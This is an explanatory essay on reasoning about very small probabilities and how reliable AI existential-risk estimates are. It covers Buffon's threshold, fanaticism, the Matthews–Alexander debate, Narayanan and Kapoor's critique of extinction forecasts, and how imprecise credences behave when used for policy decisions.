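Someone who uses Buffon's threshold is timid. She accepts the first 9,205 exchanges but refuses the next one, which is no worse a deal, because it would take her probability just below 1 in 10,000. The threshold also barely protects her from recklessness, since by then she has swapped a certain year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unimaginably long life.

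Other timid theories put an upper limit on how valuable anything can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people here would then depend on what has happened in distant galaxies. If those galaxies have already contained enough happy lives to bring the universe close to the limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would have only trivial value. Reckless theories have a different drawback, which is that they rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every guaranteed finite good.

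Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the reckless view fanaticism. The view also applies to disasters. However bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

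Philosophers have not solved this problem, but most decisions about AI can avoid it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 0.01%. The problem is hardest to avoid when a decision depends on the probability that one person's action will prevent a catastrophe, which can be far smaller.

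### Ignoring something without ruling it out

A bank can ignore a possibility in one decision without believing it is impossible. Suppose its credence that an AI system will break its encryption is one in a million, and a break would lose it $10 billion. The expected loss is $10,000, so the bank declines to spend $5 million on a second layer of encryption. If it then sees three independent results, each 20 times as probable if the encryption is going to fail as if it is not, its credence rises to 0.8% and its expected loss to about $80 million, so it should buy the second layer. If the bank had started with a credence of zero, no such results could have raised it.

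In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes what goes wrong when people assign a probability of zero to a possibility they have ignored. They become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between equal risks of a bad outcome and a much worse one. They also refuse to bet on the possibility at any price. A bank that reasoned this way wouldn't pay a dollar for the second layer of encryption, and would see no reason to choose the safer of two systems that cost the same.

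It is therefore safest to ignore a possibility only temporarily, and only when deciding about a particular cost. The bank can keep its estimate on file and decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider.

### Alexander's reply to Matthews

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of the people he met cared more about the risk of AI destroying humanity than about global poverty. According to an extract in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021), they commonly told him that even a very small chance of reducing the risk mattered more, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future.

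Matthews objected that nobody knew the probabilities well enough. A $1,000 donation to an AI safety charity might lower the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, saving 10³⁵ lives on average, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, saving far less than one.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶ was absurdly small. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a series of unlikely events happens. He gave rough probabilities for each, some of them for a particular second:

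- A tornado sucks him into the air: 10⁻¹²
- A meteorite hits him: 10⁻¹⁶
- Terrorists blow him up: 10⁻¹⁵
- Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders are the candidates in the next presidential election: 10⁻⁴
- The election is a tie: 10⁻²
- He wins the lottery twice in a row: 10⁻¹⁶

The product of these probabilities is 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who puts the chance that the donation helps at 10⁻⁶⁶ is claiming that it is ten times less likely to help than all of these events are to happen together.

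Alexander went too far in adding that nothing ever has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶. The chance that a well-shuffled pack of cards will be in any particular order is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which people can calculate because they know how many orders there are. But no one has a comparable model of what a donation does, and even a small chance that someone's reasoning is wrong would make the probability far higher than 10⁻⁶⁶.

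But his reply doesn't show that 10⁻¹⁷ is right. A donation might also increase the risk, for example by paying for research that speeds up dangerous AI. The decision depends on the chance that the donation prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. That difference could be zero or negative even if neither chance is zero, so the enormous number of future lives might count for or against donating.

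Alexander wrote that people worried about AI seldom relied on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers of lives. Most of them thought the risk was substantial, so the disagreement was about AI itself.

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews writes that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had assumed that governments, banks and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing if AI was going to matter so much, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now thinks he should have taken AI more seriously, but he doesn't defend the calculation with 10⁵² lives.

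### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Some critics reject such probabilities altogether. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it today. Deutsch agrees and regards probabilities of future discoveries as prophecy. The date of AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, whereas an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century because no one's new ideas will change its orbit.

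The argument is strong against detailed predictions. Someone in 2010 would have had to invent much of the technology to describe how the systems that won olympiad golds in 2025 would work. But people can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Hassabis, for example, had no proof when he made his nearly correct prediction about a Millennium Prize Problem.

If Popper's argument did rule out assigning probabilities to future discoveries, it would also rule out probabilities of zero and one. Saying that AGI will never arrive, or that it won't arrive soon, is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Critics who accept the argument should expect to be surprised, which is a reason to keep their credences away from zero and one.

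### Probabilities as a basis for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower criticism. They object to governments using estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, but not to researchers or companies making them. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people an explanation, and that these estimates lack one.

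They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using a physical model and thousands of observed small impacts, but nobody has such a model for AI risk. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on a graph.

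A good record on other questions wouldn't help much, they argue, because ordinary scores hardly penalize exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the one without that limit had the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

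These huge numbers depend on the setup. Suppose two forecasters instead answer the same 300 independent questions, one always saying 1% and the other always saying one in a million. If none of the events happens, that is already evidence against the first forecaster, by the rule of three. For AI extinction, the harder problem is finding 300 events similar enough to count.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. They say a forecaster who is unsure of a probability has reason to report the upper end of her range, because the log score penalizes underestimates so severely. But a number near the upper end is often correct. If she thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her own estimate should be the average, about 0.5%.

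Their criticism applies less to forecasts of capabilities than to forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can look at past scores on AI tests, and questions about those scores resolve every year.

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) defends giving probabilities to one-time events, including AI catastrophes, because people need some way to express degrees of doubt. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", but the second is far less likely. "Unlikely" also covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing, though a space agency might plan differently for each.

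Alexander also argues that some people's forecasts are useful. The forecasting team Samotsvety is well calibrated, and an oil trader who used its forecasts would do better than one who used random numbers. He admits that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

AI forecasts that have already resolved support him up to a point. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, described how he expected the world to look in 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Matthews cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026; the actual total was on course for $650–700 billion. People are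 more likely to write about successes like these than about failures, but the successes are hard to explain if AI forecasts are merely made up. None of these forecasts tests anyone's ability to estimate the probability of extinction.

### What one number leaves out

Alexander says that a probability doesn't have to show how much you know. You should give heads 50% whether you know the coin is fair or think it's biased but have no idea which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence you have can ask.

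This is true, but the amount of evidence can affect decisions. Suppose the second coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and you consider these equally likely. If you toss it once and get heads, your probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 82%. For the fair coin, it stays at 50%. It can therefore be worth paying for a test toss of the second coin but not of the fair one, even though both forecasts started at 50%.

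Some people prefer to give a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. When evidence arrives, they update every number in the range using Bayes' theorem. A person who thinks nobody can know whether an AI chemist is coming by 2030 might choose the widest range, from 0 to 1 inclusive. That range prevents her from learning anything, although it looks like the most modest choice.

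Suppose she sees a result that is 20 times as probable if an AI chemist is coming as if one isn't. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change. Every probability in between rises, but a lower one, with a twentieth of its odds, rises to take its place. For example, 50% rises to 95%, and 4.8% rises to 50%. Her range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and will continue to do so after every later result with a finite likelihood ratio.

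The same replacement happens if her range excludes zero and one but includes every number between them. In log-odds, that range is a line with no ends, so moving it 13 decibels to the right leaves it unchanged. The same shift would raise both ends of a range such as 0.1% to 10%.

| Starting range | After one result | After three independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
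| 0 to 10% | 0 to 69% | 0 to 99.9% |
| 0.1% to 10% | 2% to 69% | 89% to 99.9% |
| 10% to 60% | 69% to 97% | 99.9% to 99.99% |

In the second row, only the bottom of the range is zero, but this is still a problem because the bottom never rises. In the third row, the person's starting numbers differ by a factor of 100, but she ends up fairly confident whichever she uses. The range can also widen, for example if she is unsure how strong the evidence is.

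### Deciding with a range

A decision-maker can sometimes use a range of probabilities without choosing a single number. If the bank's range is 0.1% to 10%, its expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion, so the second layer is worth $5 million at every probability in the range. If the range is 0.01% to 1%, the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million. Whether the layer is worth $5 million then depends on which probability the bank uses, so the bank has a reason to pay for research that might narrow the range.

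A probability range from 0 to 1 means an expected loss between nothing and $10 billion. If a cautious bank planned for the highest probability in its range, it would pay almost $10 billion for protection, and it would do the same for every other threat it refused to estimate. It would be more vulnerable to Pascal's mugger than a bank that gave his story a probability of one in a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show how governments could use unreliable estimates. The middle half of the experts' answers about extinction runs from 0.25% to 12%. At every number in that range, a precaution that would remove the whole risk is worth having if it costs a thousandth of what is at stake, and not worth having if it costs a fifth. Estimates within the range lead to different decisions only when the precaution costs between 0.25% and 12% of what is at stake. Adding the superforecasters'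 estimates would extend the range almost to zero and put even the precaution costing a thousandth in dispute, so governments would still have to decide whose estimates to include.

In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander welcomes its recommendation that governments adopt policies compatible with a range of risk estimates. But Englander argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also impossible to be confident that restrictions on AI would make it worse.

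*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, summarises a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to build society's resilience. They still oppose drastic measures that would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

In November 2025, Kapoor and others also published a paper with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, which describes a much faster and more dangerous future than Kapoor expects. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports independent audits, openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The two groups could recommend all three without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.
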